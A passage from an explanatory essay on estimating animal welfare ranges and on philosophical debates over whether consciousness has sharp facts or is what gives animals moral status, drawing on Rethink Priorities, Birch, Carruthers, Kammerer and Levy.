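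The researchers combined the results using several models. The simplest adds up the traits, so an animal with good evidence for 40 out of 100 human traits would score 0.4. As in the project's estimates of sentience, they generally treated a trait that nobody had studied as missing. They left out a model that gave every sentient animal the same range as a human, because critics could accuse them of biasing the results.

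Some animals can see a light flicker at speeds where humans see a steady glow, which might mean that they have more experience per second. The researchers also gave this possibility some weight, and they adjusted each estimate for the probability that the animal is sentient.

| Animal | Median welfare range (human = 1) | 5th to 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Pig | 0.515 | 0.005 to 1.031 |
| Chicken | 0.332 | 0.002 to 0.869 |
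| Octopus | 0.213 | 0.004 to 1.471 |
| Bee | 0.071 | 0 to 0.461 |
| Salmon | 0.056 | 0 to 0.513 |
| Shrimp | 0.031 | 0 to 1.149 |
| Silkworm | 0.002 | 0 to 0.073 |

The chicken's figure compares how good or bad a moment can be for a chicken and for a person. It doesn't account for how long each lives, so it doesn't mean that three chickens are worth one person. Rethink Priorities gives the example of an animal that has half a human's range and lives for 10 years. Its capacity for welfare over a lifetime is a sixteenth of that of a human who lives for 80 years.

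The chicken's figure also includes some doubt about sentience. Duffy reports a median probability of sentience of 0.904 for chickens, so the range for a chicken known to be sentient would be roughly 0.37. Duffy also reports a version that includes neuron counts among the models, which gives chickens a median of 0.327. Adding neuron counts therefore changes the figure very little, but relying on cortical neurons alone makes it about a hundred times smaller.

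### Two charities

Suppose one charity persuades egg producers to give up cages, and each dollar it spends moves two hens out of cages for a year. Another prevents fatal diseases, and each $100 it spends gives someone an extra year of healthy life (both figures are invented).

To compare the charities, we also need to know how much better a hen's life is outside a cage. In an illustration from Rethink Priorities, a caged hen's life is halfway from neutral to the worst life possible for her, and an uncaged hen's life is a quarter of the way. The illustration assumes that the best and worst lives are equally far from neutral, so a year without a cage gives the hen a quarter of the difference between a neutral year and the best possible one. Multiplying by 0.332 makes this gain worth 0.083 of a healthy human year. With the cortical figure, it is worth about 0.0008.

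| Weight given to a chicken | Value of $1,000 to the hen charity, in healthy human years | Value of $1,000 to the human charity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.003 (cortical neurons) | 1.6 | 10 |
| 0.332 (median welfare range) | 166 | 10 |
| 0.002 (5th percentile) | 1 | 10 |
| 0.869 (95th percentile) | 435 | 10 |

The hen charity does about 17 times as much good as the human charity using the median welfare range, but less than a sixth as much using cortical neurons. The last two rows show that a donor who fully accepts Rethink Priorities' method should still be unsure which charity is better, because the cortical figure falls within the method's range of uncertainty.

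The hen charity would still rank higher with the cortical figure if it could improve more than about 13 hen-years per dollar. Saulius Šimčikas estimated that corporate campaigns up to 2018 had affected between 9.6 and 120 chicken-years per dollar, with a middle estimate of 41. Someone who weighs animals by cortical neurons could therefore have had good reason to fund those campaigns, though later ones may cost more per hen.

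Some advocates have gone further and argued that cage-free campaigns do about 1,000 times as much good per dollar as the best human charities. Emily Oehlsen, who led global health and wellbeing grants at the funder then called Open Philanthropy, replied that this seems to value 0.85 chicken-years of reform as highly as a year of human life. In the example above, 12 chicken-years of reform equal one human year. With a welfare range of 0.332, even moving a hen from the worst possible life to the best for a year would be worth only 0.66 of a healthy human year, so the thousandfold claim needs more generous assumptions elsewhere.

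### How much depends on the method

The list of traits is the easiest part of the estimate to criticise. It records each trait as present or absent, so a hen gets the same credit for parental care as a human. Rethink Priorities acknowledges this and says its figures could change considerably if, for instance, shrimps turned out to reach only the second of ten levels of reversal learning. It also considers it implausible that bees have a wider range than salmon, but kept the result because it had no principled way to correct it. Many of the traits it knows least about involve emotion, which ought to matter most.

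A deeper problem is that adding up traits seems to measure variety, not intensity. An animal with twenty kinds of feeling doesn't necessarily suffer more from a broken leg than one with five. Rethink Priorities says that humans seem to have a greater variety of good and bad feelings, and that variety probably doesn't matter if hedonism is true. It defends counting each trait on the grounds that some theory of what feelings do links the trait to intensity. That is a reason to include the traits, but it doesn't explain why their total should be proportional to how bad an animal's pain can be.

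The animals' figures depend less on hedonism than one might expect. Rethink Priorities thinks rejecting it might reduce them by about two thirds. A chicken would then be worth 0.11 of a human, still about 35 times the cortical figure.

The weights given to the models may matter more. *Discussions of p sentience of small animals miss the point* objects that Fischer's later book devotes only about a line to these weights. The book assigns 60 percent to adding up traits, 30 percent to a model based on neurophysiology, and 10 percent to the equality model, which gives every sentient animal a human's range. Even a model with a small weight can dominate an average. If someone gives 10 percent to the equality model and 90 percent to one based on cortical neurons, her average value for a sentient chicken is 0.103, and nearly all of it comes from the equality model, which she thinks is probably wrong.

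The average also depends on the unit. Suppose she gives each of those two models a 50 percent chance of being right. A chicken is then worth about 0.5 humans on average, so two chickens equal a person. But if she uses chickens as the unit, a person is worth either 1 or 320 chickens, which averages about 160. Using medians avoids some of this problem, but a donor who wants to maximise expected value needs an average.

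Another criticism is that a simple formula almost reproduces the results. Grilo (2025), in *Total number of neurons and welfare of animal populations*, divides an animal's neuron count by a human's and raises the result to a power. With an exponent of 0.188, the formula explains 78.6 percent of the variance in the estimates from Fischer's book. The table applies the formula to a chicken, using whole-brain counts.

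| Power | Chicken's welfare range | What the power implies |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | Neurons make no difference |
| 0.188 | 0.33 | A tenfold wider range takes about 209,000 times as many neurons |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | A tenfold wider range takes 100 times as many neurons |
| 1 | 0.003 | The range is proportional to the number of neurons |

Animals with more neurons tend to have more of the listed traits, so a count of traits would follow neuron numbers to some extent even if neurons had nothing to do with intensity. The match therefore doesn't show that the long list of traits was just a way of counting neurons. Many other measurements increase with brain size and might fit nearly as well. Grilo has suggested a similar formula based on energy use, but Fischer replied that warm-blooded animals burn extra energy to keep their temperature steady, which has no obvious connection with how much they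 can feel. A good fit with neuron numbers likewise doesn't explain why neurons should matter.

The formula still helps show where people disagree. Grilo's best guess is a power of 0.5, which makes a chicken worth 0.05 of a human. At the invented prices above, $1,000 for hens would then be worth 25 healthy human years, and the hen charity would still do more good.

Fischer accepts many of the criticisms. He calls the figures placeholders and regrets giving the point estimates so much prominence. He thinks the more important conclusion is that the farmed vertebrates probably have welfare ranges within a factor of ten of a human's. Critics also object that the project repeatedly made choices that favoured animals, and he replies that they need to show that those choices were mistaken. He is right that favouring animals isn't an error in itself, but critics can cast doubt on the estimate by showing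 that the traits give little information about intensity either way, without having to prove that chickens feel much less than humans.

### Profiles instead of a ranking

Perhaps no single number could describe how rich an animal's experience is. *Dimensions of Animal Consciousness* (Birch, Schnell and Clayton, 2020) proposes giving each species a profile with five dimensions.

| Dimension | What varies | Example |
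|---|---|---|
| Perceptual richness | How much detail an animal experiences through a particular sense | Elephants probably have richer experiences of smell than humans but less detailed vision |
| Evaluative richness | How many things an animal weighs as good or bad, and how finely | Rats put up with more cold to reach a sweeter drink |
| Unity | Whether all its experiences belong to one point of view | In most pigeons, what one eye learns in part of its visual field doesn't transfer to the other eye |
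| Temporality | How far experience forms a continuous stream and extends to remembering and planning | Ravens plan ahead for tasks in which they will need a tool |
| Selfhood | How far an animal is aware of itself as distinct from the world | Cleaner wrasse, a kind of fish, scrape at a mark they can see only in a mirror, though scientists dispute what this means |

On this approach, asking whether a human is more conscious than an octopus hardly makes sense. A crow might plan further ahead than another animal but have less unified experience. One species could still rank above another if it scored higher on every dimension. Otherwise, a single score would require deciding how much unity is worth compared with planning, which can't be determined by experiment.

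Birch and colleagues offer only tentative profiles. They acknowledge that their dimensions may need splitting, since an animal might see a wide area in little detail or a small area very sharply. In *The Explanandum*, Veit (2023) uses the same five dimensions to study what he calls phenomenological complexity. Neither proposal gives a donor a way to divide money between hens and people, but a donor can use the profiles to ask which differences between hens and people are relevant.

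Mazor and colleagues consider it an open question which of the dimensions contribute to suffering. Evaluative richness seems the most relevant, but it isn't the same as intensity. A hen that can distinguish only three degrees of pain might find the worst of them as bad as a human finds the worst of ten.

Unity could also affect how many subjects we count in one animal. Birds lack the thick bundle of fibres that joins the two halves of a mammal's brain, and Birch and colleagues ask whether each bird might be a pair of conscious subjects. The evidence doesn't settle this. If each hen were two subjects, a charity that freed 2,000 hens from cages would be helping 4,000 subjects, and a donor who multiplied the number of hens by one subject's welfare range would count only half of them.

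## What if consciousness has no sharp facts, or is not what matters?

Giving a bee a 47 percent probability of being sentient assumes that the bee either is sentient or isn't, and that better evidence would move the figure towards 0 or 100. Some philosophers think there is no fact about whether bees are sentient, and perhaps none for most animals. Others think the fact would matter less than people suppose, because an animal can matter morally without being conscious. More experiments on bees won't settle either dispute.

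### Borderline cases

Suppose consciousness requires a layered neocortex. The layers evolved gradually, so some ancestors of today's mammals must have had a cortex that was neither clearly layered nor clearly unlayered. There would be no definite answer to whether those animals were conscious. Many people find this hard to accept, because even the faintest experience seems either present or absent. Birch (2022) argues in *Materialism and the Moral Status of Animals* that materialists, who think the mind is entirely physical, should accept it anyway, because brain structures that evolve gradually have borderline cases.

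He considers this indeterminacy mild. Every living mammal clearly has a neocortex, so the borderline cases may all be extinct. Moral duties also have borderline cases. In *Preserving the Normative Significance of Sentience*, Dung imagines someone who ought to give $10 a month to charity but has no duty to give a million. No single extra cent could end the duty, so for some amounts between the two, there is no definite answer about whether the person ought to give that much. Few people would conclude that nobody ought to give anything.

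Birch worries more about a radical version, in which the unclear cases could include nearly every bird, fish, octopus and insect.

### One word for two properties

The radical version arises from a popular form of materialism that philosophers call type-B. According to type-B materialists, consciousness is a physical property, but nobody could discover this just by reasoning from the physical facts. That is why we can imagine zombies even though they couldn't exist. Building on work by the philosopher David Papineau, Birch argues roughly as follows:

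1. Our beliefs about a thing usually help to determine what our word for it refers to. "Platypus" refers to platypuses partly because people correctly believe that they are mammals that lay eggs.
2. If type-B materialism is true, many of our beliefs about consciousness are false, such as the belief that it is irreducible to anything physical. The true ones are too thin to single out one property.
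3. Experts can't settle the matter for us. Someone confused about arthritis can rely on doctors to know what it is, but textbooks on consciousness refer readers back to their own experience.
4. "Consciousness" must therefore refer to whatever physical property is present when people judge that they are having an experience, and absent when they aren't.
5. At least two properties fit. One is functional, such as a signal's entry into a global workspace. The other is the neural mechanism that does this job in human brains, which probably depends on the neocortex.
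6. In humans these two properties always occur together, so nothing determines which of them the word refers to.

A crow might have the functional property without the neural one. "The crow is conscious" would then be true on one reading and false on the other, and we couldn't learn which reading was right even from a complete map of the crow's brain. Ned Block, who noticed a similar problem, thinks there is a fact about such cases that we can't discover, while Papineau thinks there is no fact to discover.

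Birch connects this to ethics with his higher priority principle. If a being consciously experiences the satisfaction or frustration of its interests, those interests deserve more priority than the interests of a being that behaves similarly but isn't conscious. If it is indeterminate whether the crow is conscious, it is also indeterminate whether its interests deserve this priority. A mouse's interests would determinately deserve it only if all mammals share the neural property, and Birch leaves open whether they do.

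The philosopher Nicholas Shea has suggested that the word "consciousness" might refer to whichever of the two properties explains why the predictions we make using the idea of consciousness succeed. For example, we predict that people will probably remember later what they consciously see now. But Birch replies that both properties explain why such predictions succeed, one in terms of what the brain does and the other in terms of the neurons that do it. We could distinguish between the two explanations only by studying an animal with one property but not the other, and whether the predictions hold for such an animal is part of the dispute.

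Dung avoids the problem by rejecting type-B materialism and recommending type-A materialism, on which our concept of consciousness is already partly about what minds do. We believe, for instance, that a being that reports an object is usually conscious of it, and that Blockhead, which takes its responses from a table, is not conscious. Such beliefs could determine which functional property "consciousness" refers to, much as the rough idea of a clear liquid that freezes at 0°C determined that "water" refers to H2O. There would then be a definite fact about whether crows are conscious.

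This may be enough for crows but is less helpful for bees, which don't report anything or look up their behaviour in a table. Even if our beliefs favour a functional property over a neural one, they may not settle whether a bee's way of sharing information is similar enough to ours, which is the specificity problem again.

Dung also argues that three claims can't all be true: type-B materialism, the moral importance of sentience, and the claim that moral status is mostly determinate. He rejects type-B materialism because he finds it the most doubtful of the three. Birch says that rejecting a theory of mind merely because its consequences are bleak would be wishful thinking. Dung isn't doing that, since he has independent reasons for thinking that sentience matters. But his argument also requires confidence that a bee's moral status is determinate, and it is hard to see what would justify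 that confidence.

### Four rules for unclear cases

A farmer has to decide how to treat hens even if there is no fact about whether they are conscious. Birch considers four rules for such cases.

| Rule | Main difficulty |
|---|---|
| You may treat the animal as conscious or as non-conscious, but you must be consistent | One arbitrary choice settles how you treat every bird, fish and insect |
| Treat the animal exactly as if it were conscious whenever it might suffer | If you can save only one of two animals from torture, the one that is definitely conscious gets no priority |
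| Do the same, but always put definitely conscious animals first | A small benefit to one mouse outweighs any benefit to any number of hens |
| Do the same, but give definitely conscious animals some extra weight | Somebody has to decide how much |

The last two rules have a further problem. Birch imagines that a species of bird evolves human-level intelligence and begins to think about ethics. It is indeterminate whether their word for experience refers to the functional property they share with us or to the particular neurons of a bird's brain. If we may give mammals priority because they have our kind of neurons, then these birds may give other birds priority and discount the interests of humans.

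If both species based their ethics on the functional property they share, the birds would have no reason to discount us. This is a reason to use that property even if the meaning of "conscious" doesn't require it, since nobody has explained why the type of neuron should matter morally. But then we would be choosing the property on moral grounds, and it would no longer be clear that consciousness itself is what matters.

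When precautions are cheap, the choice between the last three rules may make little difference. The faster machine on the invented cricket farm was worth about $33,000 a year. If the 20 percent in that example is the probability that crickets have the functional property, and definitely conscious animals count ten times as much as unclear cases, the machine is worth about $3,300, still more than its $2,000 price.

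### Carruthers changes his mind

Peter Carruthers, who argued in 1989 that nearly all animals' pains are unfelt, now thinks the question of whether they are felt has no answer. Birch uses an analogy to describe the argument of Carruthers's 2019 book, *Human and Animal Minds*. A woman often calls places "that sort of neighbourhood". The people in all these places are fairly prosperous, and few own guns. We could find out how her phrase applies in a country where prosperous people own many guns by taking her there and seeing what she says.

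Carruthers thinks "conscious" works like her phrase. Each of us picks out some of our own experiences and forms the idea of "that sort of thing". To apply the idea to a bat, someone would have to become aware of the bat's mental states from the inside and say whether they were of the same sort. Nobody can do this, and Carruthers thinks there is no fact about what the person would say. He concludes that there is no fact about whether any non-human mental state is conscious, presumably including those of dogs and chimpanzees.

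This conclusion is more sweeping than Birch's but easier to resist. Carruthers's two properties are both functional: having a workspace of some kind, and having one organised just like a human's. Birch thinks Shea's suggestion might work here, because one description may contain just enough detail to explain how experience is connected with memory and imagination. The word could then refer to the property described at that level of detail.

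Carruthers doesn't think his conclusion should make people care less about animals. Kammerer, in *Ethics without sentience*, quotes him as saying that "much can remain unchanged" for anyone who already thinks we should prevent bad things from happening to animals. An animal in pain usually wants the pain to stop, and it can fail to get what it wants whether or not there is a fact about what the pain is like. Kammerer replies that many people originally cared about an animal's pain because of how pain feels, and they can't give up that reason and carry on as before.

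### If introspection misleads us about pain

Kammerer is an illusionist, meaning he thinks phenomenal consciousness seems to exist but doesn't. On this view, a woman who burns her hand really is in a state that makes her cry out and want relief. When she attends to that state, it seems to have a private quality that no brain process could have, but illusionists think nothing has that quality.

On a weaker form of illusionism, consciousness exists and is a brain process, but introspection gives us a false picture of it. Kammerer argues that materialists have to accept at least this much, because pain doesn't seem like a pattern of activity in neurons.

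If the strong form is true, consciousness can't be the basis of animals' moral status, because neither animals nor humans have it. If only the weak form is true, Kammerer thinks the indeterminacy argument still applies. Integrated information theory might avoid this argument by assigning every system a definite amount of consciousness, but he notes that it also ranks some very simple networks as more conscious than people.

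His other argument concerns our justification for thinking that felt pain is bad. People are surer of this than of almost any other moral claim, because they seem to need only attend to their own pain to know it. But if introspection misleads us about what pain is, we have less reason to trust it about whether pain is bad. Pain may still be bad because of how it feels, but we could no longer claim special certainty about that. It would be one moral opinion among others, and people have held mistaken ones before. Kammerer mentions that most ancient Greeks apparently saw nothing intrinsically wrong with slavery.

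Dung replies that introspection is reliable about some things and not others. It may mislead the woman about whether her pain is physical, but materialists still trust it when she says that she is in pain or that she sees a red tomato. Her judgement that "this is bad" seems reliable too, because a brain process could be bad. He adds that we don't depend on introspection alone, since we also think surgery is much worse for a patient who feels it than for one under anaesthetic, even if both will recover equally well.

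This is a good defence of the claim that something about pain is bad, but it doesn't show that the bad thing is the feeling. When the woman judges that "this" is bad, she has both a feeling and a strong wish for it to stop. A general anaesthetic removes both. Kammerer could therefore accept her judgement, and the judgement about surgery, while saying that pain is bad because of the frustrated wish. In *Sentientism still under threat*, Kammerer (2024) replies to Dung that his defence has three flaws.

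In earlier work, Dung argued that illusionists can keep investigating animals much as before. There is a good case for this, because whatever makes people believe that they have experiences is a real state of their brains, and researchers can look for something similar in a trout. Experiments with morphine or masking would still be relevant. But researchers would have to decide which part of the human state to look for. They might find the part that makes people believe in a private inner quality in very few animals, but find the part that makes an injury unpleasant and hard to ignore in many.

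### Wanting without feeling

Levy (2024), in *Consciousness Ain't All That*, argues without relying on illusionism that mental properties other than consciousness may be enough for moral status. He accepts that pain is bad largely because of how it feels, but disputes the claim that a being with no experiences couldn't matter in the way that people do.

Philosophers often support that claim with a thought experiment devised by Charles Siewert. In Uriah Kriegel's version, God offers you a life in which you achieve everything you want but never experience anything again. Kriegel says that accepting would be no better for him than being destroyed and replaced by a duplicate. Levy suggests that a Greek of Homer's time, who prized glory above life, might have accepted the offer for his own sake. This shows at most that some people may not share Kriegel's reaction. As Levy acknowledges, the Greek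 might agree that losing all experience is like dying and still think that glory is worth dying for.

Levy has a better argument against specific claims about why consciousness matters. Some philosophers say that consciousness gives people dignity because only they can have their own experiences. Levy replies that a silent thought about giraffes is just as private, whether or not it feels like anything. Gwen Bradford imagines a prisoner who wants his children to flourish, and says that he is much better off if he is aware that they do. Levy points out that this awareness gives the prisoner information, which a being with access consciousness could also have without phenomenal consciousness.

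He also thinks that consciousness alone can't explain why we may treat some animals differently from people. If every conscious being were inviolable, we couldn't kill a few mice to protect a store of grain. If richer experience meant higher status, mantis shrimps might outrank us, since their eyes have at least 12 kinds of light-sensitive cell and ours have three for colour. The mouse example is a problem for philosophers who think consciousness by itself makes a being inviolable, but not for Singer, who can say that a mouse's suffering counts and still accept that killing mice is sometimes permissible.

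Levy and Dung disagree less than one might expect. Levy allows that consciousness may be sufficient for moral value, and Dung claims only that it matters in some cases, not that nothing else does. They could both be right about every animal that has feelings as well as wants, but their arguments support different conclusions about a being that has wants and no feelings.

Kriegel describes such a being, a robot child whose mother begs you not to dissect it. He thinks one would have to be seriously confused to believe that dissecting it would be wrong. Levy suspects that it would be as wrong, or almost as wrong, as dissecting a human child. Powell and Mikhalevich (2020), in *Affective sentience and moral protection*, agree with Kriegel. They argue that plants, slime moulds and robots can represent goals in some sense, but that failure doesn't frustrate them because they feel nothing. The example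 of the man with an unfelt urge to turn on radios supports their position, though it is much simpler than the case of a robot that can plan, reason and plead.

### Which insects and machines would count?

Levy doesn't say how simple a mind can be and still matter. *Consider the agent in the arthropod* (Delon, Cook and colleagues, 2020) argues that insects, crabs and their relatives can have moral standing whether or not they are sentient. Kammerer mentions a much lower possible threshold, since on some views even bacteria value some states of affairs over others. The table gives rough judgements comparing that low threshold with a higher one based on access consciousness.

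| Candidate | Treats some outcomes as better than others | Makes information widely available for choosing what to do |
|---|---|---|
| Bumblebee choosing between heat and weaker sugar water | Yes | Probably |
| Fruit fly attracted to food only when hungry | Yes | Perhaps |
| Nematode that has learned to avoid something harmful | Yes | Probably not |
| Bacterium swimming towards food | On some views | No |
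| Simple program that learns from rewards | Yes | No |
| Robot with a global workspace | Yes | Yes |

The low bar seems too low. Birch cites an experiment in which larger sums of money motivated people more than smaller ones, even though the amounts appeared too briefly for them to see consciously. The brain apparently assigned value to the sums without any experience of them. Hardly anyone would think that this unconscious process had interests of its own. A simple program that learns from rewards also assigns value, and most people don't think that switching it off wrongs it.

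Kammerer answers that wants come in degrees. A bacterium's wants would count for very little, and a person's deepest concerns for much more. But bacteria are so numerous that their wants may still add up to a lot. We could set bacteria aside when the question was whether they are sentient, but not if they definitely have wants and every want counts.

The higher bar avoids this problem, and it fits Levy's arguments better because they rely on information being available to the whole creature. Bees would probably meet it, and nematodes probably would not. A robot with a workspace would also meet it, even if we were sure the robot felt nothing. Anyone who finds that unacceptable has a reason to think feelings are necessary.

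Researchers can study wants more easily than feelings, which is an advantage of basing ethics on wants. They can measure how much heat a bee will tolerate for sugar without knowing what the heat feels like to the bee. But Dung points out that wanting, like any other physical property that might give a being moral status, has borderline cases too. We could use a definition of wanting to decide which creatures qualify, but somebody would have to choose the definition, and a strict one might exclude the fruit fly.

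### What people should do on any of these views

On all of these views, people should avoid causing mice needless agony, provided that the neural property in Birch's argument is common to all mammals. A mouse would then have both of the properties that "conscious" might refer to. The mouse still wants the agony to stop if Carruthers is right that there is no fact about its experience, or if illusionists are right that nobody has experiences.

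The views agree nearly as much about boiling lobsters. Someone who thinks that sentience is what matters, and that there are facts about it, has good evidence that lobsters might suffer. Three of Birch's four rules would require a cook to treat the lobster as conscious. On Kammerer's view, the cook should consider whether the lobster wants to escape, and its behaviour suggests that it does. Only Birch's first rule would let the cook treat lobsters as non-conscious, but he would then have to treat other animals in the same position as non-conscious too. For the neural and functional properties, those animals include hens and parrots, and few cooks would want to treat them that way.

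None of these views justifies dismissing a bird or a fish just because it has no neocortex. At most, the lack of a neocortex would make the animal's moral status indeterminate, rather than show that it has none.

Research on what animals avoid, seek and give up also remains useful whichever view is right. The biologist Marian Dawkins recommends basing animal welfare partly on what animals want, at least until scientists understand consciousness better, and Kammerer would do so permanently.

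The views lead to different choices when helping one animal means not helping another. A donor who followed Birch's third rule would help people before hens, however many hens were in cages. Under the second rule, she would weigh a hen's suffering as if the hen were definitely conscious. Kammerer would have her ask how much the hens want to leave their cages, and whether a hen's wants are complex enough to count for as much as a person's.
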